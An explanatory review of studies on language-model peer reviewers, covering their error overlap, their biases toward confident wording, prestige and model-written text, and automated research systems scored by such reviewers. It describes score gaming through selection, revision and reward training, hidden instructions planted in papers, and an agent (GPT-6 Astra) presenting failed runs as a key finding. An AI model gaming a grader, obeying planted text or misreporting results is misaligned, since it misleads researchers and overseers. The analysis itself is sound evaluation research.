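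Five older automated reviewers had mixed results on errors already in the papers. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human reviewers on 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The study pooled the flaws that people and models had raised, used a language model to discard invalid ones, and counted how many of the rest each reviewer had found. Human reviewers found 31% of the critical flaws, DeepReviewer 35% and CycleReviewer 22%. Some systems beat people on single measures, but none matched people on every measure. These results are weak evidence about the best reviewers of late 2026, because the systems predate current models and a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did the judging.

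### Criticism of novelty

Models also differ from people in what they write about. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' reviews of 676 rejected ICLR papers with area chairs' summaries of the human reviews. They classified the strengths and weaknesses by what they addressed, such as the method or the experiments, and by whether they concerned novelty, validity, clarity or impact.

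In Shin and colleagues' study, all eight models concentrated on technical validity. They often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it, whereas area chairs did both. Even when the researchers counted any two points in the same category as a match, the best model's F1 was only 0.37. A model can question an experiment using only the paper, but to dispute novelty it has to know earlier work. It also reads the authors' claims of novelty, which usually begin in the abstract.

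The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025 and did not search the literature, so current agents may do better. *PRISM* found that one system's statements about novelty were better supported by earlier papers than those of human reviewers. But that measure covers only the statements a reviewer makes, so it would not reveal a reviewer who never questions a paper's novelty.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had GPT-4o rate finance papers from two 2024 meetings, then checked which ones the three leading finance journals published within two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published. All of this predictive power came from GPT-4o's ratings of correctness and exposition, and its ratings of originality and significance added nothing. Adding a referee guide with instructions to weigh importance did not help. GPT-4o is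 an old model, and newer ones may judge significance better.

### What a panel of models is worth

Several models together could cover each other's gaps if they miss different things, but the panel of eight models mentioned earlier was equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others, who tested that panel in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), found that each model agreed with human scores about as well as another person did, but that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

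A short calculation shows why this matters. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers depart independently from a paper's long-run average score t, so that averaging k scores divides the variance E by k. If the departures of any two reviewers correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is instead

E · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

The panel is therefore only as good as this many independent reviewers:

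k_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With eight models and a ρ of 0.3, k_eff is 8/3.1, or about 2.6 independent reviewers. Adding more models barely helps, because k_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

If a panel of eight models is worth 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is between 0.24 and 0.33, assuming that each model is as accurate as one person and that people's errors are independent. Human errors are somewhat correlated too, so the models' true ρ is probably higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem outside peer review. Nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another provided only about two independent votes' worth of information.

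The models also missed some of the same weaknesses. Even pooled, their reviews left out 33% to 47% of those that human reviewers had raised. Human reviewers might not have done better, since in Kim and colleagues' study a single human reviewer missed about three quarters of another's criticisms. According to Newsroom America, the main measure also gives models no credit for problems that only they raised.

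Baumann and colleagues found signs of shared errors in a smaller test. They used reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and Claude to score 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. If the AI scores agreed only because both reflected t, then 0.49 would be the reliability of one model's score. Given a reliability of 0.33 for a single human reviewer at ICLR 2025, a model's score should then correlate at √(0.49 × 0.33), or 0.40, with one human reviewer's score, and more strongly with the average of several. The much lower figure of 0.15 suggests that the AI scores had something in common besides t that human scores lacked. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 60 papers, and GPT-5's scores had a much higher rank correlation of 0.60 with the human averages in the small test described earlier.

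The AI reviews were also more alike in their text, even across different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Baumann and colleagues argue that this uniformity has a practical drawback, citing the lower AUC of AI scores for ICLR 2026 decisions (0.710, compared with 0.822 for human scores). That gap is weaker evidence of shared errors, because the human scores helped determine the decisions.

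Discussion does not seem to correct shared errors. When the models in Mueller's study read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to human scores. Nine models then acted as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human ones. Some difference was likely, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on those human reviews. Mueller also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

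Pooling works better for finding errors than for scoring. A panel finds an error if any member does, whereas an average score improves only to the extent that the members' mistakes cancel out. In Litvak's test, the combined systems found 22 planted errors that the best single system had missed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six review systems on astrophysics papers with inserted errors. The correlations between the errors that any two systems found ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so systems with similar success rates often caught different errors. But pooling also collects every member's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

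## Do wording, length and author names change the score?

If several models favour the same style of writing, they will overrate the same papers, and averaging their scores won't correct the bias. This bias is hard to detect from scores for ordinary papers. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for automated reviewers, found that models' scores tend to rise with a paper's length, while human scores often don't. This correlation can't show whether the models are rewarding length itself or the additional experiments and fuller explanations that longer papers may contain.

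### Changing one feature at a time

An intervention test can separate them. Researchers take a paper, change one surface feature while keeping the results fixed, and have the same model score both versions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, set this out formally for research ideas. An idea has a substance S and a style of presentation T, and J(S, T) is the score that a model gives it. The effect of changing the style from T to T′ is

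Δ = J(S, T′) − J(S, T).

Since S is the same in both terms, a difference in quality can't explain a nonzero average Δ. This holds only if the rewriting leaves S unchanged, which is hard to guarantee when a language model does it.

A model's scores vary between runs, so a changed score for one paper is weak evidence of bias. A bias should shift scores in the same direction across many papers. Ji and colleagues' main style measure averages the size of the gap between the scores of a restyled idea and a plain paraphrase, so it ignores direction. Their value of 0.566 for models without style correction may therefore include some random variation.

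A model could also pass the test by giving every idea the same score, so Ji and colleagues changed the substance of each idea too, by adding useful information, removing support or introducing a logical flaw. The models gave the better version a higher score in only 50.4% of comparisons. Ties counted as failures, so this isn't the same as guessing, but the models often missed changes that should have affected their scores. They were judging descriptions of ideas, which contain less evidence than full papers.

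### Fluent and confident wording

*Style over Substance?* ran an intervention test on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each paper. Two versions differed in features that linguists associate with native and non-native English, such as range of vocabulary and variety of sentence structures, but the non-native version was still grammatically correct. The other two made the same claims with more or less confidence. Six models then reviewed each version separately, without author names. Claude Opus 5 wrote both versions in each pair, so a general preference for machine-written text could not explain a difference in their scores.

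The main measure is the preference ratio:

ratio = (share of papers whose first version scored higher) / (share of papers whose second version scored higher).

Papers whose two versions get the same score count in neither share, and a ratio of 1 means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, a ratio of about 7. The ratio measures how consistently scores move in one direction, not how far they move.

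| Reviewer | Native over non-native | Native over non-native, if told to weigh style | Confident over cautious | Accepted only in the confident version | Accepted only in the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
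| Qwen3-VL | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Native-associated wording made little difference under normal reviewing instructions, and none of the ratios differed significantly from 1. The much higher ratios in the next column come from a check on 126 of the papers, in which the models were told to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favoured native-associated writing by 6.8 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.3 to 1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 2.2 to 1. These three models could evidently detect the difference, but it normally had little effect on their overall ratings. Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.7 showed no significant preference even with these instructions, so the rewrites may have been too subtle to reveal a bias in those two.

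Human reviewers may be more biased than models against non-native English. *Style over Substance?* cites a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues that found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. If that holds more widely, current models do not share the bias, at least for grammatically correct papers.

Confident wording had a much stronger effect. All six models gave the higher score to the confident version significantly more often than to the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions an average of 4.58 out of 10 and the cautious ones 4.17. If a rating of 5 or more counts as acceptance, it accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict also differed between versions for many papers, but it often accepted only the cautious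 one, and its scores vary a lot even when it rereads the same text. The verdicts of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL almost never differed because they accepted nearly everything.

### A penalty for hedging

*Style over Substance?* concludes that models reward confident rhetoric, but its results are better evidence that they penalise hedging, the use of words such as "may" and "suggests" to make a claim less certain. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The confident versions were therefore much closer to ordinary scientific writing than the cautious ones were.

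All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the originals higher. Three of the models also reviewed versions with further edits. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing boosters, words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim, lowered only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered their scores. Heavy hedging therefore risks a lower score, but adding confident words to a normal paper doesn't reliably raise it.

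Whether the penalty is unfair depends partly on whether the hedges weaken the claims. The rewriting instructions required every claim to keep its strength, but in one published example, a method for changing a paper's style "while preserving" its content became one "seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could reasonably give this weaker claim less credit. The cautious versions also averaged 0.895 out of 1 on an automated check of factual consistency, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones.

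The scores on individual criteria are harder to defend. All six models gave higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence when the wording was confident, although both versions reported the same experiments. Writing "shows" instead of "may suggest" does not make a result matter more to later research. Native-associated wording had a more appropriate effect, because four models gave it higher scores for clarity and scores on the other criteria were largely unchanged. Conferences ask reviewers to assess clarity, so clearer writing justifies a somewhat higher score.

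It is less certain whether people also penalise hedging. *Style over Substance?* cites a simulated review experiment by Sayegh and colleagues that found a modest association between writing style and reviewers' recommendations. In the PeerRead work described earlier, the phrase "state of the art" in an abstract helped a classifier predict ICLR decisions. Neither result isolates the effect of confidence, so the models may have learned their bias against hedging from human reviewing or from somewhere else.

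### Agreement with people despite the bias

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest confidence effect of the six models, but its scores for the original papers were very close to those of human reviewers. *Style over Substance?* held out one human reviewer per paper and compared that reviewer's score and each model's score with the mean score of the remaining reviewers. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, the held-out humans 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

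This measure favours reviewers who rarely give extreme scores, so it doesn't prove that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges papers better than a person does. But the model also separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71, so its agreement with people doesn't come only from giving every paper a typical score.

A model can agree closely with human reviewers and still have a strong style bias, because the agreement figures come from unaltered papers. Few of these contain nearly as many hedges as the cautious versions, so the bias seldom affects their scores much. The bias could even increase agreement if human reviewers shared it or if weaker papers happened to contain more hedges. In either case, comparing the model's scores with human scores on unaltered papers would not reveal the bias.

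### Automated rewriting

Baumann and colleagues tested how much a single automated rewrite could raise a paper's score from AI reviewers. They took 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and gave each paper's source file, along with an AI review of it, to a GPT model. The model revised the text without running new experiments, and no person checked the result. They tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

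This is a weaker test of wording alone than the one in *Style over Substance?*. The rewriting model had seen a review, so it could respond to specific criticisms, and some of its edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The 0.45-point increase is therefore the effect of the whole text-only revision.

The rewritten papers contained more hedges and more emphatic words such as "robust". They added only a few hedges, whereas the cautious versions hedged heavily, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the penalty for hedging. The extra hedges may even have helped where the review had criticized exaggerated claims.

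In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to hold the content fixed more strictly by having a language model polish only the phrasing of human-written papers, one paragraph at a time. With 40% of the text polished, the average score from an automated reviewer rose from 5.69 to 5.94. A preference for machine-written text could explain part of the increase in both experiments, although *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews were not especially lenient towards papers written with AI help.

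Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a manuscript more readable and correct its grammar. To the objection that the rewritten papers were therefore better, they reply that these rewrites had no human oversight, added no evidence, and could leave authors responsible for false statements they had not noticed. They also found that rewriting made the papers more alike. Average similarity between different papers' abstracts and introductions, measured with text embeddings, rose by 6.5%. If many authors revised this way, scientific writing could become more uniform even if each paper were easier to read.

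These are good reasons not to encourage unsupervised rewriting, but they don't show how much of the 0.45-point increase was undeserved. Baumann and colleagues used only AI reviewers to score the rewritten papers. If human reviewers had scored both versions without knowing which was which, they might also have preferred some of the rewrites. Any part of the increase that appeared only in the AI reviewers' scores would be better evidence of a bias specific to models.

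Text hidden in a paper can also change a model's score, as Teo and colleagues found, and most conferences forbid it.

### Length

The evidence on length is weaker than the evidence on hedging. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* by Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), four models' ratings of economics papers rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. This correlation has the same problem as the one in *MMReview*. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 different proportions of each paper. Its average rating was about 3.0 out of 6 when given 1% of the text or less, and between 3.5 and 4.0 when given at least half. But cutting a paper removes arguments and results along with words, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

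Ji and colleagues came closer to a controlled test with a verbose version of each idea, meant to have a longer description but the same substance. Their overall results combine this version with other styles, such as overconfident wording and grand claims about the future, so they don't isolate the effect of length. Models also don't always favour longer papers. In experiments by Li and colleagues, machine-written papers scored higher than human-written ones, even though the machine-written papers were shorter.

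Length can also sway people, as in the trial of padded reviews that Shah described. It tested how people judge reviews rather than papers, but a model trained on human preferences could have learned a similar bias.

### Author names and affiliations

Author identity is easier to test than wording because researchers can replace the name on a paper without changing the text. Many journals, unlike ICLR, show reviewers the authors' names, and authors who upload a draft to an automated reviewer may leave their names on it.

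In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 ICLR 2025 submissions. They attributed each paper to invented authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but most comparisons were ties. For papers that ICLR had accepted, GPT-4o mini rated the version from the highly ranked university higher in 15.3% of comparisons and the version from the lower-ranked one higher in 6.2%.

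Many of the ties occurred because the models had to give whole numbers. Before choosing a rating, a model assigns a probability to each possible one, so researchers can calculate an expected rating:

expected rating = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10).

With Ministral 8B, the stronger university won 4.3% of comparisons between whole-number ratings of accepted papers, but 68.6% of comparisons between expected ratings. The weaker university's share rose from 1.5% to 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that later training has hidden the model's bias without removing it. A simpler explanation is that small shifts in probability often leave the most likely whole number unchanged. If the expected rating rose from 5.62 to 5.64, that would count as a win but would hardly ever affect a decision.

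Some affiliations changed decisions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rejected 17.5% of the papers it had accepted without author details when a weaker university was added, and 10.3% when a stronger one was added. The difference of about seven percentage points is a better measure of the prestige effect than either figure alone, since adding any author details changes the prompt and can change the verdict. Models also gave higher ratings when the author was a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate, or had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none. The effects of gender were smaller and varied in direction.

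Some of the apparent effect of university prestige may be a response to countries or author names. Several of the lower-ranked universities were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the invented authors had names typical of those countries. The highly ranked universities were in the United States, Europe and China.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, reduced this problem by pairing universities in the same American state. They compared Harvard with Bridgewater State University and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini judged ten articles from the journal *PNAS* as both editor and reviewer, with 40 invented author names. A less prestigious university had these effects:

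- The quality score fell by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer.
- Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2% when it acted as reviewer.
- Rejections by the editor before review did not change significantly.

The average effects of gender and race were even smaller, at 0.3% or less. However, the difference between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

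Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 responses, enough to measure even small effects for these ten papers, but ten papers are too few to estimate well how much the effects vary between papers. All ten had also already passed review at a selective journal. The same small change in score could reverse more decisions among borderline submissions, so the low rejection figures may understate the effect at a conference.

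Famous names had a larger effect in the economics experiment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attributed 330 papers to leading economists, to people with randomly generated names or to nobody. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher on a six-point scale when they carried the names of leading male economists than when they were anonymous. This was more than the difference between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Random names made no significant difference, so the increase seems to come from the economists' reputations. Three of the four models favoured famous economists, the exception being Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all four favoured papers attributed to MIT or Harvard.

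Human reviewers have a similar bias, and it may be stronger. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Huber and colleagues sent potential reviewers a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers, 22.6% recommended rejection when shown only the laureate's name, 48.2% when shown no name, and 65.4% when shown only the little-known researcher's name. The experiment used a single unpublished paper, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for models. Still, models could easily have learned from text written by people to associate prestige with quality.

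Models are less likely to have learned to favour famous authors from ICLR's double-blind reviews, and testing a model on anonymous ICLR papers can't reveal whether it does. Double-blind conferences have decided that reputation should not affect the score, though it can be useful when a reader can't check the work. In these experiments, the papers were identical.

The simplest remedy is to remove names and affiliations before a model reads the paper, which is easier to enforce for a program than for a person who can search the web. This doesn't always work. GPT-4o-mini could identify who actually wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers without internet access, because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage of the work. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers.

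## What happens when an automated research system is graded by such a reviewer?

An automated research system is a program in which language models propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. It can produce papers faster than people can read them, so its developers often have another model grade them. A reviewer's biases do more damage here than at a conference, because the system can write a hundred drafts and keep the one with the highest score.

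### Four uses of the score

Developers use an automated reviewer in four main ways:

- Measurement: they grade finished papers to compare versions of their system.
- Selection: they keep the papers with the highest scores and discard the rest.
- Feedback: the system reads the review and revises its paper.
- Reward: they train the model that writes the papers to get higher scores.

The risk grows from each use to the next. Suppose a paper's score is s = q + b, where q is the score that human experts would give it on average and b is the automated reviewer's bias for or against that paper. In measurement, b makes the number wrong but leaves the papers as they are. Selection favours drafts with a high b as well as those with a high q. If q and b vary independently and roughly normally across drafts, then

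gain in q = Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(b)) × gain in s.

If bias accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores, drafts that score one point higher are, on average, only a quarter of a point better.

Selection is limited to papers that already exist. With feedback, the system can change a paper to answer the reviewer's complaints, and rewording a claim takes much less work than running another experiment. A reward changes the writing model itself, so a habit that raised b in one paper can reappear in all later ones. The formula gives no protection with feedback or a reward, because the system can raise b without changing q.

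In practice, using the reviewer to measure a system overlaps with using it to train one. A team that keeps adjusting its system until the average score goes up is using measurement as a slow kind of training.

### The AI Scientist's trend line

The AI Scientist mainly uses its reviewer for measurement. Lu and colleagues had the Automated Reviewer grade papers that the system wrote with different underlying models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Scores rose with the model's release date, which accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Lu and colleagues conclude that better models write better papers and that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

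The slope of this trend line is the slope of q plus the slope of b. If the reviewer is equally lenient towards old and new papers, b is constant, so the line is too high but has the right slope. Leniency would still undermine another of their conclusions, that papers from recent models approach borderline acceptability for a workshop, because that conclusion depends on how high the scores are. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, so there is little reason to trust the level of its scores.

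A reviewer that is sensitive to style causes a worse problem, because b can then rise over time. If newer models write in a style the reviewer favours, scores will go up even if the research stays the same. The reviewer, which runs on o4-mini, may also favour text from models similar to itself. Style probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since newer models also do better on coding tasks that a program can check. But the trend line can't show how much of the rise is due to better research. Researchers could have people grade a sample of papers from each generation of models. They could also have the newest model rewrite the oldest papers without changing the results, and see how much of the score gap disappears.

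Scores also rose with the number of experiments. The later version of The AI Scientist searches a tree of experiments. It writes and runs code for several experiments, a model picks the most promising one, and the next experiments build on it. Lu and colleagues varied the number of experiments from about 5 to 30 and graded 30 papers at each setting. The average scores were all between about 3.2 and 4.0, well below the threshold of 6 that the 2024 version of the reviewer used.

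More attempts could well produce better evidence, but they also give the system more chances to find a result that looks good by luck, since the model chooses attempts partly by their performance numbers. A reviewer that sees only the paper cannot easily tell when this has happened. The AI Scientist partly guards against it by repeating experiments with different random seeds.

### Three papers at a workshop

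Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers, with the organisers' consent, at an ICLR 2025 workshop for negative results, I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three, about a training method that had failed to help neural networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two scored below it.

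The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned from the start. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), Sakana AI, which led the project, adds that the workshop never did the final meta-review, which could in theory have led to a rejection.

This was an achievement for a system of early 2025, but the test was easy to pass. If each of the three papers had the workshop's average 70% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass was 97%. People had also filtered the system's output at each stage and picked the three papers. Lu and colleagues reply that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, but among many others and at a greater total cost. This is a good defense of the claim that the system can write an acceptable workshop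 paper, but it doesn't show how often the system does so.

The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and judged that one met the standard for a workshop and none met that for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year. They found mistakes that a specialist would notice at once, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook author instead of its inventors.

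Because people chose the three papers, the workshop did not test whether the Automated Reviewer can choose good ones. The human scores also cover only three papers from one version of the system, too few to check the trend line.

### Model reviewers and model-written papers

Lu and colleagues checked their reviewer against decisions on papers written by people. Its accuracy could be quite different on papers written by models. Li and colleagues tested this in LLM-REVal, a simulation in which one set of models writes papers and another reviews them. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each one's keywords. The writing system designed experiments but predicted their results, because running them would have taken too long.

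DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers and an area chair, with a rebuttal in between. Its scores had correlated at 0.50 with human scores on ordinary ICLR papers. In the simulation, DeepSeek-R1 scored the model-written paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written paper higher in 26%. It accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores differed by only 0.28 points (6.21 and 5.94), but the acceptance threshold of 6 lay between them, so a small bias changed many verdicts.

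Li and colleagues checked whether the model-written papers deserved their scores by taking the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper outscored the human-written one by the most. Two people compared the papers in each pair without knowing which one a model had written. They chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model-written one in 33.3%, and the rest were ties.

Raters favoured the human-written paper in 17 judgements and the model-written paper in 10. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that the human-written papers were better. It is stronger evidence that people did not share the preference of DeepSeek-R1, which had favoured the model-written paper in all 15 pairs. The sample probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the pairs with the widest gaps are the ones where the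 reviewer is most likely to have made a large error. But the human-written papers had their figures and appendices removed so that raters could not recognise them, which probably made them look worse.

A reviewer can favour model-written papers in general or its own writing in particular. GPT-4o and a Gemini model also scored the DeepSeek papers above the human ones, by 0.18 and 0.35 points on three of the topics, so DeepSeek-R1's preference was probably not just for its own family's writing. But Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, in which models tended to prefer their own answers to those of other models or people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

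This is a problem for any system whose writer and reviewer use the same model, because the reviewer may miss the writer's mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests at the research organisation Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If it had graded its own write-up, it could easily have rewarded that finding.

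LLM-REVal also points to a bias about subject matter. Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitation", while model-written papers with more of these words scored higher. Li and colleagues suggest that the reviewer penalises problems described in a negative tone and rewards those described positively. This is only a correlation, and the papers could have differed in other ways. If the suggestion is right, a research system that works to raise its score would learn not to report failures, the kind of result that the workshop in the AI Scientist test had asked for.

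### Choosing papers for a conference

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used model reviewers for selection on a larger scale (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Every paper had an AI system as its first author. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each rated the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers then accepted 48.

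| Model | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers had used past ICLR papers to adjust the reviewers' instructions so that their scores would correlate better with human scores. This did not bring the scores to the same level, and the three models' scores were still almost two points apart. Gemini's average distance of 2.73 is more than half the width of the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected its authors had presented only their positive results.

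GPT-5's scores were reasonably close to the human ones, especially since each paper had only one human score, which is noisy. However, people read only papers that the models had already rated highly, so nobody knows how many of the other 174 an expert would have liked. The comparison is also little evidence of how far GPT-5's scores would be from human scores on an ordinary submission.

Separate programs checked for some problems, so the model reviewers did not have to catch everything. One searched the web for each paper's references and found at least one suspicious reference in about 56% of submissions. Another found two papers with hidden instructions to the reviewers. Developers of research systems have also used the conference as a test. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), for example, reports submitting its system's work to get feedback from the AI reviewers.

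### Revising a paper to satisfy the reviewer

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) presents a system that turns a person's research question into experiments and a report. As the system writes the report, an adapted version of the 2024 AI Scientist reviewer scores each draft. Three more reviewer agents then read the finished report, and an agent in the role of a PhD student decides whether to stop or go back to the experiments.

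The system wrote 15 papers, one on each of five questions with each of three models. Ten PhD students reviewed three papers each on the NeurIPS form. Their overall scores were much lower than the automated ones:

| Model that wrote the papers | Automated score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Average | 6.1 | 3.8 |

Accepted NeurIPS papers average about 5.9. The automated reviewer scored these papers slightly above that, and the students scored them two points below it. The reviewer and the students also ranked the models in opposite orders. With five papers per model and such small differences, the reversal could easily be chance, but the automated scores would not have helped in choosing a model. The gap between the automated and student scores was largest for clarity (3.6 against 2.4 out of 4) and smallest for significance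 (2.9 against 2.3).

The students may have been harsher than conference reviewers, and they had no human-written papers to compare with. General leniency in the automated reviewer probably isn't a full explanation either, because with GPT-4o and a threshold of 6, the original AI Scientist reviewer accepted about as many ICLR papers as the conference did. The adapted version may be more lenient, or it may overrate model-written papers. The system also revised its drafts using this kind of reviewer, which could have raised their scores further. Separating these causes would require both human and automated scores for the first drafts, which are not available.

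LLM-REVal gives a better idea of what revision does. Li and colleagues had the writing system use the model's reviews to revise papers that scored below 6. Average scores rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written ones. Some of this increase would have happened without revision, because papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when they are scored again. After two rounds, the reviewer had accepted all the model-written papers. It still rejected 5% of the human-written ones after five rounds, although human reviewers at ICLR had given those papers middling scores and the conference had accepted one of them.

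Part of the improvement was real. Two of the researchers compared the old and new versions of the model-written papers and agreed that 81 of 174 criticised points had improved. (Their counts of the comments add up to 194, which would lower the share from 47% to 42%.) They had excluded 56 criticisms that no change to the text could fix, such as requests for another model or baseline. Such criticisms often matter most to whether a result is true, and a system that only edits its text can only make them less noticeable.

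### Training on the reviewer's scores

Weng and colleagues trained a writing model, CycleResearcher, with CycleReviewer's scores, and the results show how far a score can move away from human opinion. CycleReviewer looked like a good choice because its scores on ICLR 2024 papers differed from the average of a paper's other reviewers by a mean of 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for an individual human reviewer.

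Training went through these steps:

1. The researchers collected the reference lists of 4,152 recent machine learning papers.
2. From each list, CycleResearcher wrote three complete papers.
3. CycleReviewer scored all three. The highest-scoring paper became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example.
4. The researchers trained CycleResearcher to make the preferred paper more likely than the rejected one, then repeated the process with the updated model.

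For step 4, they used a method called SimPO. It gives each paper y the value

r(y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that CycleResearcher would write that paper, |y| is its length and β is a constant. Dividing by length prevents long papers from having a low value merely because they contain more words. Training then reduces the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − γ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and γ is the margin by which the preferred paper should lead. A second term in the loss keeps the text coherent. Without it, the papers became repetitive and their average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

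The loss contains no information about why one paper beat the other. This matters because CycleResearcher made up its experimental results. Weng and colleagues required this to speed up training, and they state that the results are not real. If a paper won because its invented numbers looked more convincing, training made the model more likely to invent such numbers again. Neither CycleReviewer nor a person reading only the paper could have determined that the experiments never took place.

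The reward may also favour convention. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), fine-tuning on existing reviews mainly teaches a model stylistic and structural conventions, and CycleReviewer learned to score papers through such fine-tuning.

CycleReviewer and human experts gave these average scores:

| Papers | CycleReviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
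| CycleResearcher, one draft | 5.36 | not scored |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Accepted papers written by people | 5.69 | 6.4 |

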